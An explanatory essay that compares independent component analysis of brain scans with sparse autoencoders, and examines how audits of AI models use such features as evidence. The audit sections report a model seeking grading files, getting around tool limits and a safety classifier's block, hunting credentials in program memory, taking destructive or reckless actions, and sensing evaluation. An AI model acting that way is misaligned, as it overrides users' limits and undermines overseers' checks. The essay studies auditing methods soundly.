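# Lessons from independent component analysis in brain imaging for auditing AI models

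## What do brain imaging's ICA and the feature dictionaries of language models have in common?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that splits mixed signals into parts that are as independent of one another as possible. Researchers have used it to analyze brain-imaging data since the late 1990s. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a language model into parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers who study how language models work internally began using SAEs in 2023. Both methods are decompositions, meaning that they rewrite measured activity as a sum of simpler parts that the analyst does not specify in advance. Developers and outside auditors now use the parts that SAEs produce as evidence in safety audits, which are structured examinations of whether an AI model behaves or could behave dangerously.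 How far auditors can rely on this evidence is an open question, and brain-imaging researchers have worked on a very similar one for a quarter of a century.

### Scans and the ICA model

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become active, oxygen-rich blood flows in, usually more than the tissue consumes. Hemoglobin that carries oxygen disturbs the scanner's magnetic field less than hemoglobin that does not, so the signal from the region rises, peaking about four to six seconds after the neurons fire. Every one to three seconds, the scanner records one number for each voxel, a box of tissue a few millimeters across that typically holds a few million neurons. A scan therefore produces a large table with a row for each time point and a column for each voxel. Each column mixes the effects of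 the volunteer's task, unrelated brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, head movement and scanner artifacts.

The textbook version of this problem is a room with two speakers and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of both voices, and someone who does not know the weights has to recover the voices from the recordings. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, a widely used tutorial, begin there. For a brain scan the model is

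X = AS

X is the scan, with p rows (time points) and n columns (voxels). Each row of S is a spatial map that gives one component's strength at every voxel. Each column of the mixing matrix A is one component's time course, which gives how strongly the component's map is present at each time point. In brain imaging, a component is a map together with its time course. The analyst has only X and looks for an unmixing matrix W (the inverse of A when A is square) that yields the maps as S = WX.

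One equation with two unknown matrices has infinitely many solutions. ICA narrows them down by assuming that the maps are statistically independent, so that a voxel's value in one map carries no information about its value in another. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. For example, if a pair of numbers is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the two numbers are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1.

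A small example of Hyvärinen and Oja's shows how the method exploits the assumption. Take two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each spread evenly between −√3 and √3, which gives each a mean of zero and a variance of one. Mix them as follows:

x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂
x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂

When s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −0.5, the instruments read x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.5. Anyone who knew the weights could recover the sources from these readings, using s₁ = (3x₂ − x₁)/4 and s₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2. Someone without the weights has only the measured pairs. The sources fill a square when plotted against each other, while the mixtures fill a slanted parallelogram and have a correlation of about 0.87.

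The first step is whitening, a linear transformation that removes the correlation between variables and gives each a variance of one. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated directions in order of their variance, is one way to do this. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but one tilted at an unknown angle. The remaining step is a rotation, which correlations cannot determine because whitened data stay uncorrelated under any rotation.

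The shape of the distribution can help identify the sources because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to look more like a Gaussian (a bell curve) than the variables themselves do. The direction in which the data look least Gaussian is therefore the best candidate for a single source. Kurtosis is one measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian. For a variable with unit variance, it is the average of the fourth power minus three, which is zero for a Gaussian. Each source in the example has a kurtosis of −1.2, compared with −0.6 along a direction halfway between them. As the analyst turns the axis through a full circle, kurtosis reaches −1.2 four times, at s₁, s₂, −s₁ and −s₂.

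Those four equally good answers show that ICA does not determine the sign or order of the sources. It does not determine their scale either, since doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves X unchanged, so analysts give every component a variance of one. These ambiguities are harmless within a single analysis, but they make it harder to compare two, because component 7 of one run may be component 31 of the next with its sign reversed.

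Gaussian sources are a more serious obstacle. Two of them, once whitened, form a round cloud, so the data cannot show which rotation recovers the sources. In *Independent component analysis*, a review of later advances, Hyvärinen (2013) lists three conditions under which the components are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to order, sign and scale: the components are independent, they are non-Gaussian, and the mixing matrix is square and invertible.

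### How ICA entered brain imaging

In the 1990s, researchers usually analyzed a scan by writing down the time course they expected the task to produce and looking for voxels that correlated with it. The results depended on how accurate that expectation was. In 1998, McKeown, Makeig and colleagues proposed ICA as an alternative in *Analysis of fMRI Data by Blind Separation Into Independent Spatial Components*. They also pointed out that task-related changes typically make up less than a tenth of the signal, even in active areas. They applied ICA to eight six-minute scans from four volunteers. Three of the volunteers alternated between naming the color of a rectangle and the Stroop task, in which one names the color of a word's lettering while the word spells a different color. The fourth did a memory task. ICA extracted 144 components from 144 time points.

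In each of the eight scans, exactly one component had a time course that closely followed the 40-second alternation of the tasks, although the algorithm had no information about when the tasks changed. The map of that component largely overlapped the regions found by correlation and also included frontal regions that correlation had missed. Other components followed the task for only part of the time, oscillated, or drifted slowly. When McKeown and colleagues added simulated head movement to real data, ICA separated it cleanly. The experimenters could recognize the component that matched the task because they knew the task schedule, which ICA did not provide, but they had no comparable reference for interpreting the other 143 components.

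Running ICA separately on each person's scan made it awkward to compare people, because each run put its components in an arbitrary order. In 2001 Vince Calhoun and colleagues introduced group ICA, which gives everyone in a study the same list of components. The analyst shortens each person's scan with PCA, stacks the shortened scans along the time axis, runs ICA once on the stack, and then reconstructs each person's own version of each component.

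The 1998 model had another weakness. It contained no noise term, so every fluctuation in the data had to go into some component. Beckmann and Smith, in *Probabilistic Independent Component Analysis for Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, published in 2004, showed what can follow. In a scan of a person watching a flickering checkerboard, standard ICA produced one clear map of the primary visual areas. It also produced three further components whose time courses correlated with the stimulus at more than 0.3 and whose maps defied easy interpretation. Beckmann and Smith put this down to overfitting, the forcing of a noise-free model onto noisy data. They replaced the model with

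xᵢ = Asᵢ + μ + ηᵢ

where xᵢ holds the p measurements at voxel i, sᵢ the values of the sources there, μ the mean and ηᵢ Gaussian noise. The number of sources, q, is now smaller than p. If the data really arise in this way, the decomposition is unique as long as the analyst extracts no more than q components. That is a comforting theorem with an uncomfortable premise, since nobody knows q beforehand.

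### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of d numbers that later layers work on. In GPT-2 Small, an early model, d is 768. Many of these numbers respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

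This is possible because most features are seldom active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in a single dimension, where positive numbers represent the first feature and negative numbers the second. A decoder that responds to the sign can tell which feature is active, and it fails only when both are active together, which is rare if each is rare. As the features become sparser, such a decoder recovers both almost perfectly, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. ICA's unmixing matrix is a linear decoder, so it has this limit, and an SAE adds the nonlinearity needed to overcome it.

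Its equations are short. In slightly simplified notation, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give them as

h = σ(zE + b)
ẑ = hD + c
L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

Here z is the activation of one token. The encoder, a matrix E with an offset b, turns it into a longer list h of m numbers, where m is much larger than d. The function σ enforces sparsity. In the basic version it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while the popular TopK variant keeps only the k largest entries. The decoder, a matrix D with an offset c, uses h to compute ẑ, a reconstruction of z. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the loss L small, and leaves the language model unchanged. The first term of L penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the entries of h, weighted by the constant α. A larger α gives fewer active entries but a worse reconstruction.

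Each feature in this learned dictionary consists of a row of D, which is a direction in activation space, and the corresponding entry of h, which measures how strongly the feature is active on a given token. The equations don't specify what a feature means. The most common way to interpret one is to collect the passages of text on which it is most active and describe what they share.

### Matching the parts

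The two methods line up as follows.

| Role | ICA of a brain scan | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | The p measurements at one voxel | The activation of one token |
| Number of dimensions | Time points, p | Width of the activation, d |
| Pattern that a part contributes | Time course (a column of A) | Feature direction (a row of D) |
| Where a part is active | Spatial map (a row of S) | Strength of the feature across tokens |
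| How one reads a part off the data | Unmixing matrix W | Encoder, followed by σ |
| What the fit favors | Non-Gaussian components | Few active features |
| Number of parts | Model order | Dictionary size, m |
| Remainder | Noise, in the probabilistic version | Reconstruction error, z − ẑ |

ICA of brain scans normally maximizes independence across voxels, so voxels are its samples, as tokens are for an SAE. The rows on time courses and maps are therefore correct, though they may look reversed. A neuroscientist who looks up the brightest voxels of a map is doing the same thing as an auditor who reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly.

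The two methods also have related objectives. Many ICA algorithms search for the rotation that maximizes a function which Hyvärinen describes as essentially a smoothed −|u|, where u is the value of a component. Maximizing −|u| keeps absolute values small, as does the SAE's penalty α‖h‖₁. ICA stops the values from all shrinking to zero by fixing their variance, while an SAE does so through its reconstruction term. Liu and Han (2026) provide some direct evidence of the relationship in *ICA Lens*. They ran ICA on language-model activations and report that the feature directions of public SAEs are substantially more non-Gaussian than random directions, though SAE training does not explicitly aim for non-Gaussianity.

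Brain imaging researchers have disagreed about whether ICA finds independent components. Daubechies and colleagues argued in 2009, from experiments on synthetic data, that the two most popular ICA algorithms select for sparse maps rather than independent ones. Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (2013) that those experiments do not establish the claim and that the algorithms work as intended. The dispute matters little for a comparison with SAEs, because McKeown and colleagues had already observed that maps with few active voxels and little overlap are independent anyway, so the two properties often occur together in practice.

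### Where the methods part ways

ICA cannot extract more components than the data have dimensions, so a single scan yields at most as many components as it has time points. An SAE dictionary is designed to have more features than the space has dimensions, which violates the third of Hyvärinen's conditions. Uniqueness results exist for oversized dictionaries, but they rest on assumptions about how sparse the features are and how little their directions overlap. Nobody can check those assumptions directly in a trained language model, because its true features are unknown. SAE users are usually less able than ICA users to say under what conditions their results would be correct.

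A smaller difference is that a component can take both positive and negative values, while an ordinary SAE feature is either zero or positive. A voxel with a negative value has a signal that falls when the component's time course rises. A component whose positive and negative values are both meaningful may therefore correspond to two features, so counts of components and features are not directly comparable.

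Data are scarce in brain imaging but abundant for language models. A scan of the kind McKeown and colleagues analyzed has well under two hundred time points and between 5,000 and 25,000 voxels, and every additional minute requires a volunteer to lie still in an expensive machine. Collecting more activations from a language model requires little more than running it on more text. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, used between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each SAE, according to Liu and Han. An auditor with access to a model therefore seldom lacks the data to repeat an analysis. Computing power is more likely to be the constraint, since the whole Gemma Scope collection took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

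The greatest advantage language-model researchers have is that they can intervene on individual features. A neuroscientist can change the task or stimulate a patch of cortex, but cannot turn a single component up or down in a living brain without changing the rest. Researchers routinely do this with SAEs. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the decoder directions allow causal interventions, in which a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activation, or subtracts it, and checks whether the model's behavior changes as expected from the feature's label. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength and put those that need an intervention near the top, well above the claim that some property can be read from the activations. Brain imaging had to develop its standards of evidence largely without such interventions, so its practices are best regarded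 as a minimum for SAEs.

### Three decisions

Despite these differences, both methods leave the same three decisions to the analyst. The first is how many parts to extract. Vanello, Ricciardi and Landini (2015), in *Analysis of Residual Dependencies of Independent Components Extracted from fMRI Data*, warn that too low a model order loses information, while too high an order splits components or creates spurious ones, and they found no general agreement on how to choose. Whoever trains an SAE must likewise fix a dictionary size. The second decision is how reliably a part must reappear when the analyst fits the decomposition again. ICA algorithms commonly start from a random point and may stop at a poor solution, and SAE training also starts at random. Brain imagers wrote software to check this stability, such as ICASSO, which groups the components of many runs, but Hyvärinen complained in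 2013 that scientists still often reported components without any validation. The third decision is how to label each part. In brain imaging, the analyst must decide whether a component is brain signal or an artifact of a nuisance source or the fitting procedure. In an audit, the corresponding question might be whether a feature labeled "deception" is active when the model deceives, or whenever a text mentions lying.

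## How are feature decompositions used as evidence in safety audits?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview gives a detailed example of auditors acting on labels such as "deception". A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The audit's alignment assessment, which looks for unwanted behavior, combined tests of what the model did with white-box analyses, which examine its activations.

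### A search through training transcripts

Anthropic trained an SAE on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It used a copy of the model saved during post-training, the late stage of training in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. To find the features that mattered for safety, the auditors started from a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behavior, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. For each concept, an automated pipeline built contrastive pairs. Typically, one text in a pair involves the concept and the other is similar but does not, so a feature that is active only on the first is a candidate. The auditors added other features that had caught their attention in individual transcripts.

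A transcript is the record of one episode, including the model's written reasoning and the commands it ran. Anthropic sampled transcripts at intervals during post-training and took the highest value that each chosen feature reached in each one. If hⱼ(t) is the strength of feature j on token t, the pipeline flagged a transcript when

max over t of hⱼ(t) ≥ cⱼ

where cⱼ is the 99th percentile of the same maximum over a calibration set. Taking the maximum makes the search sensitive to brief events, since one token among thousands is enough. It also gives long transcripts more chances to cross the line, and the threshold flags about one in a hundred transcripts of the calibration kind whether or not anything is wrong with them.

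A Claude-based program then grouped the flagged transcripts. Anthropic removed groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invokes it. It filtered the rest for notable or concerning behavior, and people read the most concerning groups. This sorting guards against mistaking a mention of lying for a lie. But it leaves part of the judgment to a model from the same family as the one under audit, and human reviewers may never see a problem that both models overlook.

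Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that it had found through the search, but it never used feature activations directly as a training signal. If it had penalized the model whenever a deception feature was active, the model could have learned to deceive without activating that feature, which would have made the feature less reliable as evidence.

### What the auditors concluded from flagged episodes

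In one episode, Mythos Preview searched the filesystem for anything related to how its task was scored and found files that specified the grading criteria. A feature labeled "strategic manipulation" was active during the search and triggered the flag. In another, the model could not finish a web-browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and ran shell commands from there. Features labeled "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as it considered and carried out this plan.

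In a more debatable case, the model was asked for a code change that required deleting files, but a bug in the training scenario left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it was considering this, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic concluded that the model was ignoring an implied restriction and internally represented doing so as morally wrong. The company warned that training on such episodes could in principle make the model worse at following instructions in general.

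These findings depend on the features to different degrees. Any reader of the first two transcripts can see the model searching for grading files or getting around the limits of its tools. The features only brought those transcripts to a reader's attention, so the findings would hold even if the labels were wrong. In the case of the emptied files, the claim that the model represented its action as wrong depends on the label, because most readers would see a sensible response to a broken tool. Anthropic supports the label by showing the passages where the feature is most active and the words it makes more likely, but the feature might also respond to something milder, such as admitting to a departure from an instruction.

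Anthropic was more careful about a similar inference elsewhere. A safety classifier, a program that blocks dangerous actions, stopped the model from writing a risky permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave a gap in the script and a comment telling the user to add the setting at launch. Features related to policy violation and secrecy were active as it wrote the comment. A separate tool that translates activations into text indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model's circumvention of a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong. The same caution seems to apply to the guilt feature, which may mark situations where people tend to feel guilty.

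### Steering experiments

The auditors tested some other features causally, by adding their directions to the activation at every token, a technique called steering:

z′ = z + s·v

Here v is the direction and s the strength, which is negative when the experimenter wants to suppress the feature.

Anthropic experimented on a session in which a user had asked for a bug fix and a signed commit, a code change that carries proof of its author. The model lacked the credentials to sign and said so. When the user objected that it had managed before, the model searched the filesystem for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. Suppressing the feature and strengthening it both reduced the credential hunting, so the feature does not simply promote such behavior. When Anthropic suppressed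 it, the model pursued the task by ordinary means and did not consider searching the memory, whereas strengthening it made the model increasingly call the task unsafe and refuse to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more frequent, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

Anthropic suggests that such features encode both a forbidden action and its negative connotation, so that at low strength the idea of the action becomes more salient, while at high strength the connotation has the stronger effect. In support, it reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and high in arousal, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The similarity was weak, though, with a cosine of 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Whatever the explanation, an auditor who tried only one strength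 could have confidently reported that the feature causes misconduct, or that it prevents it.

A larger experiment examined destructive actions, such as deleting files that a user had not asked the model to delete. The auditors cut real transcripts just before the destructive step and let the model continue many times while steering it with SAE features, emotion vectors or persona vectors. Emotion and persona vectors require no decomposition, because researchers build them by contrasting a model's activations on chosen texts, such as stories about characters who feel a given emotion. Anthropic lists three groups with reliable effects. Positive emotions such as "peaceful" reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions. Negative emotions such as frustration and traits such as "cautious" and "analytical" had the opposite effect. All three groups consist of emotion or persona vectors,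 so the most systematic causal evidence in this part of the audit came from directions that the auditors had specified in advance, not from the SAE's dictionary.

Anthropic also found that steering the same feature could have different effects at different stages of post-training. It ran these analyses on various early versions of the model and cautions that their behavior may not fully represent that of the final model. A steering result from one version is therefore weak evidence about the released model.

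Anthropic's account of the SAE, the transcript search and the steering experiments omits several numbers readers need to judge the method. Anthropic gives the SAE's layer and training stage but not its dictionary size. It does not report training a second SAE to see whether the same features returned, or measuring how often the labels were right. It also doesn't say how many transcripts it sampled, flagged and discarded, so readers cannot tell what share of the flags led to anything.

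### Later system cards and activation-to-text tools

Anthropic's audits still use white-box evidence, though its role has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, states in its summary that the model sometimes takes reckless actions while aware that they are transgressive. The company bases the claim about awareness on interpretability analyses. It monitored activations for signs that the model knew it was misbehaving, knew that someone was evaluating or grading it, reacted negatively, or had motives for stopping tasks early, without stating any of this in its text. These claims are stronger than a flag on a transcript because the transcript's text cannot confirm them.

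In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 moved the white-box analyses into a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment. They take up about four pages, down from about thirty in April and twenty in June. Their placement suggests that Anthropic now uses them largely to check whether it can trust its behavioral tests.

The tools have changed as well. With an SAE, someone must work out what each feature means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces a written explanation directly. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The activation verbalizer (AV) turns an activation z into a passage of text, and the activation reconstructor (AR) tries to recover the activation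 from that text alone:

text = AV(z)
ẑ = AR(text)

Like an SAE, the pair is trained to make ẑ close to z, but it has to encode the information in a passage of prose instead of a few active features. It does not decompose z into a sum of parts, so the analyst has no dictionary size to choose and no features to label.

The training objective does not require the explanations to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the explanations grew more informative during training in all three Claude models they tried. In principle, the verbalizer could still settle on wordings that the reconstructor decodes correctly but a human reader misunderstands. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic warns that its verbalizer's explanations may contain invented details, but counts a concept as solidly supported if the verbalizer mentions it consistently, especially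 at several tokens. Such repetition protects against random errors but not systematic ones, since the same trained verbalizer wrote every explanation. ICASSO, by contrast, compares components from separate runs of ICA.

Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness give some idea of how well these tools perform. Anthropic ran the verbalizer on staged audit conversations, excluding those that openly mentioned testing. About 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed awareness of being evaluated, mostly without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. Anthropic also ran the verbalizer on 465 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company and found signs of awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 percent. This is close to a null control, in which the same analysis is run where there is nothing to find. The comparison is imperfect because the staged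 scenarios were also more dramatic than everyday coding, and Anthropic concedes that false detections could be more common in high-stakes real use. A second detector, a direction built from contrasting prompts, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic reasonably had more confidence in cases that both methods clearly flagged, but it is unclear which method was wrong when they disagreed.

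A more demanding test is to let auditors investigate a model whose flaw the experimenters already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents equipped with the new tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without access to the misaligned model's training data. This is better evidence of usefulness than plausible explanations are, because the agents' findings can be checked against the known flaw. It is harder to establish whether the success carries over to flaws that nobody planted.

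### How far developers and evaluators rely on this evidence

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but this is no longer its main goal. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3) that the team now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses it in production monitors. The team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues describe a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems.

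Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, auditors can learn less from reading it. They now have to rely more on evidence from activations, even though the developers of the tools that produce it treat those tools as secondary.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. One of four supporting claims is that such misalignment is unlikely given that the alignment assessment did not find it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities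 and behavior. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They judged the whole case, in which features play only a small part, so their verdict does not measure how well SAEs work. It does show that a developer and an outside evaluator can agree that risk is low but disagree about how much the assessment contributes to that conclusion.

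### From an active feature to a conclusion about the model

An auditor relies on a chain of inferences to get from "this feature was active" to "the model represented its action as wrong." The table lists the steps for the "guilt and shame" feature.

| Step | What has to be true | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | The feature does not depend on the particular size chosen | No size |
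| Recurrence | A retrained SAE would contain a close match | No retraining |
| Label | The feature tracks guilt, and not something that often accompanies it | Top passages and promoted words, but no error rate |
| Causal role | Changing the feature changes behavior as the label predicts | No steering of this feature |
| Conclusion | The model represented what it was doing as morally wrong | Stated as an interpretation of the episode |

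Each step in this chain adds doubt. If each of the first four steps had a 90 percent chance of being sound, independently of the others, all four would be sound about 66 percent of the time. At 80 percent each, the figure falls to about 41 percent. The real probabilities are unknown and the steps are surely not independent, but an auditor who considers only whether the label is plausible will tend to be overconfident.

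How much of the chain an auditor needs depends on the claim. Using a feature as a lead for human review requires the least. For example, the "strategic manipulation" feature pointed to a transcript in which the model looked for grading files. A feature can provide good leads even if it has a misleading label or would vanish at another dictionary size, and its false alarms only waste reviewers' time. Anthropic's transcript search mostly used features this way, so its missing statistics are less of a problem than they might otherwise be.

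A claim that the model represented X needs more support, because the feature itself is the evidence. Its label has to be accurate, and the feature should not be an accident of one training run. If the auditor also claims that the representation influenced the model's behavior, they need a causal test, since information can be present in activations without affecting behavior.

The hardest claim to support is that the audit found no sign of X. In an example from the Mythos Preview card, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. Anthropic observed that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search and took this as a sign that the exposure was accidental. That may well be right, but the inference requires the dictionary to contain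 a feature for the relevant intention, and that feature to be active whenever the intention is present. The audit could miss an intention represented mainly in another layer, or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

The value of a negative finding depends on the detection rate, which is how often the relevant features are active when the search is deliberate. Suppose that, before looking at any features, an auditor gives a 10 percent probability that the search was deliberate, and that the features are never active in accidental cases. If they are active in 95 percent of deliberate cases, finding them inactive lowers the probability to about 0.6 percent. If they are active in half of deliberate cases, it falls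 only to about 5 percent, and if they are active in a tenth, to about 9 percent. Anthropic reports no detection rate for these features.

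## How did brain imaging measure whether a component returns from run to run?

Anthropic's account of the Mythos Preview audit mentions no second SAE, so readers cannot tell which of the cited features would return if the company trained another. Users of ICA had the same problem. PCA gives the same answer each time it is run on the same data, but most ICA algorithms do not, and a single run doesn't show which components would return. *ICASSO* (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) describes a program that repeats the analysis many times and looks for components that recur. Himberg and Hyvärinen published a longer article on the method with Esposito in 2004, and brain-imaging researchers still use the method.

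### Why two runs differ

An ICA algorithm starts from some rotation of the whitened data and improves it in small steps until no small step helps. With dozens of components there are many such stopping points, called local optima, and which one the algorithm reaches depends on where it started. Some are poor solutions. But because real data never follow the ICA model exactly, several optima can also be about equally good, and then the data do not determine what the components are.

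Sampling error would remain even if an algorithm always found the best solution. A scan is a finite sample, and a slightly different sample would have given slightly different components. Wei, Bao and Fan (2022), in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, list five algorithms that return identical results every time. An analyst who switched to one of them would see no variation between runs, but still wouldn't know how much the components depend on that particular sample.

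Results also depend on the algorithm. No algorithm can compute exactly, from limited data, how independent a set of components is. *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection* (Pendse, Borsook and Becerra, 2011) explains that each algorithm optimizes its own approximation, so two algorithms can find different components in the same scan even when both work as designed.

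Scans of other people, or of the same person on another day, also differ in ways such as anatomy, alertness and head position. Pendse and colleagues found much lower reproducibility when they compared ICA runs across people than when they repeated ICA on one person's scan. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a component is reproducible unless they know what changed between the runs.

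### How ICASSO works

In ICASSO, the user runs FastICA, a popular ICA algorithm, many times, varying the starting point, the data, or both. Varying only the starting point tests the algorithm. To test how much the result depends on the particular data collected, the user varies only the data. ICASSO does this with the bootstrap, which builds a new dataset of the original size by drawing data points at random from the old one, so some appear several times and others not at all.

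All the components then go into one pool. Fifteen runs with 20 components each, for instance, give a pool of 300. ICASSO computes the correlation rᵢⱼ between every two components in the pool and drops its sign, which is arbitrary:

σᵢⱼ = |rᵢⱼ|

ICASSO then clusters the components, using 1 − σᵢⱼ as the distance between two of them. Each component starts as its own cluster. ICASSO repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, until it reaches a set number of clusters. The user can choose this number, and the default is the number of dimensions in the data after PCA. If a component returned in all 15 runs, its 15 copies should form one tight cluster, even if they were numbered differently in different runs.

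The stability index then scores each cluster C:

I(C) = (1/n²) Σ σᵢⱼ (i and j both in C) − (1/nm) Σ σᵢⱼ (i in C, j outside C)

Here n is the number of components in the cluster and m is the number outside it. The first term is the average similarity within the cluster, and the second is the average similarity between its members and the components outside it. The index is 1 when the members are identical to each other and unrelated to the components outside. It falls as the members become less similar to each other or more similar to those components.

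Suppose that there are three runs, that the three copies of a component correlate at 0.9 with one another, and that they correlate at 0.1 on average with everything else. The first sum has nine entries: three correlations of a copy with itself, which equal 1, and six of 0.9, because each of the three pairs counts twice. The index is

(3 + 6 × 0.9)/9 − 0.1 ≈ 0.83

The self-correlations raise the index more for small clusters. With 20 runs and the same similarities, the index would be (20 + 380 × 0.9)/400 − 0.1, or about 0.81, although the component is as stable as before.

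Finally, ICASSO represents each cluster by the member with the greatest total similarity to the others. Himberg and Hyvärinen consider this component more reliable than one from an arbitrary single run.

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried the method on two minutes of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head. After reducing 122 channels to 20 dimensions, they ran FastICA 15 times and ranked the 20 clusters by their index. Of the top seven, two came from eye movements, one from the heartbeat, two from the muscles used in biting and one from a digital watch. The fourth-ranked cluster also returned in repeated experiments, but nobody knew what produced it. When they replaced kurtosis with another measure of non-Gaussianity, the biting components became less reliable, so the index partly reflects the algorithm's settings.

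The ranking makes sense, because eyes, hearts and watches are real sources that a good decomposition should isolate. But a researcher studying the brain who kept only the most stable components would have kept mostly artifacts. The same problem arises in fMRI. In *Dynamic interactions of the cortical networks during thought suppression*, Aso, Nishimura and colleagues (2016) scanned volunteers who alternated between picturing famous buildings and trying to think of nothing. They ran ICASSO with new starting points and resampled data, but still discarded 11 of the 30 components. Six came from eye movements, fluid in the brain's ventricles and similar sources, and five lay largely outside the brain.

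### Components that return only sometimes

The stability index does not directly measure how many runs contributed to a cluster. Suppose a component appears in nearly identical form in 12 of 20 runs and is missing from the other eight. If ICASSO assigns the other eight runs' components to different clusters, the 12 copies form a tight cluster by themselves. If their average similarity to components outside the cluster is 0.1, the cluster still scores about 0.9.

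Wei and colleagues checked for such gaps by counting the members of each cluster. They used scans of two people, one receiving electrical stimulation of the lower back and the other moving a foot or imagining the movement. They applied ICASSO with 10, 20, and so on up to 100 runs. For the stimulation scan, this gave ten sets of 12 clusters per algorithm. All 120 clusters from Infomax, another widely used algorithm, had exactly one member per run. For FastICA, 21 clusters had too many or too few members, as did 48 for an algorithm called COMBI. Yet the best median index was 0.95 for FastICA and 0.92 for COMBI, so reporting the index without the cluster sizes would make these results look reassuring.

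An alternative method makes such gaps visible by requiring a match from every run. Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2008 as RAICAR, short for "ranking and averaging independent component analysis by reproducibility". RAICAR starts with the highest correlation between any two components from different runs. It finds the component that best matches this pair in each remaining run, removes the whole set from the pool, and repeats the procedure until every component belongs to a set. In the version that Pendse and colleagues use, a set's reproducibility over K runs is the average correlation across all its pairs:

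R = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ |rᵢⱼ| (over all pairs i < j)

In the three-run example, R is 0.9. In the 20-run example, RAICAR has to include a poor match from each of the eight runs that lack the component. If those matches correlate at 0.2 with one another and with the 12 good copies, R is (66 + 124 × 0.2)/190, or about 0.48. ICASSO would give the same component about 0.9. Both numbers are correct, but RAICAR's is probably closer to what a reader means by a component returning from run to run.

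### Keeping a single run

After the reruns, the analyst still needs a single set of components. ICASSO's representatives come from different runs, and according to Aalto University's *Icasso documentation*, they are usually not strictly orthogonal to each other in the whitened data. As a set, they are therefore not quite a solution that ICA itself would produce, and the user may have to adjust them.

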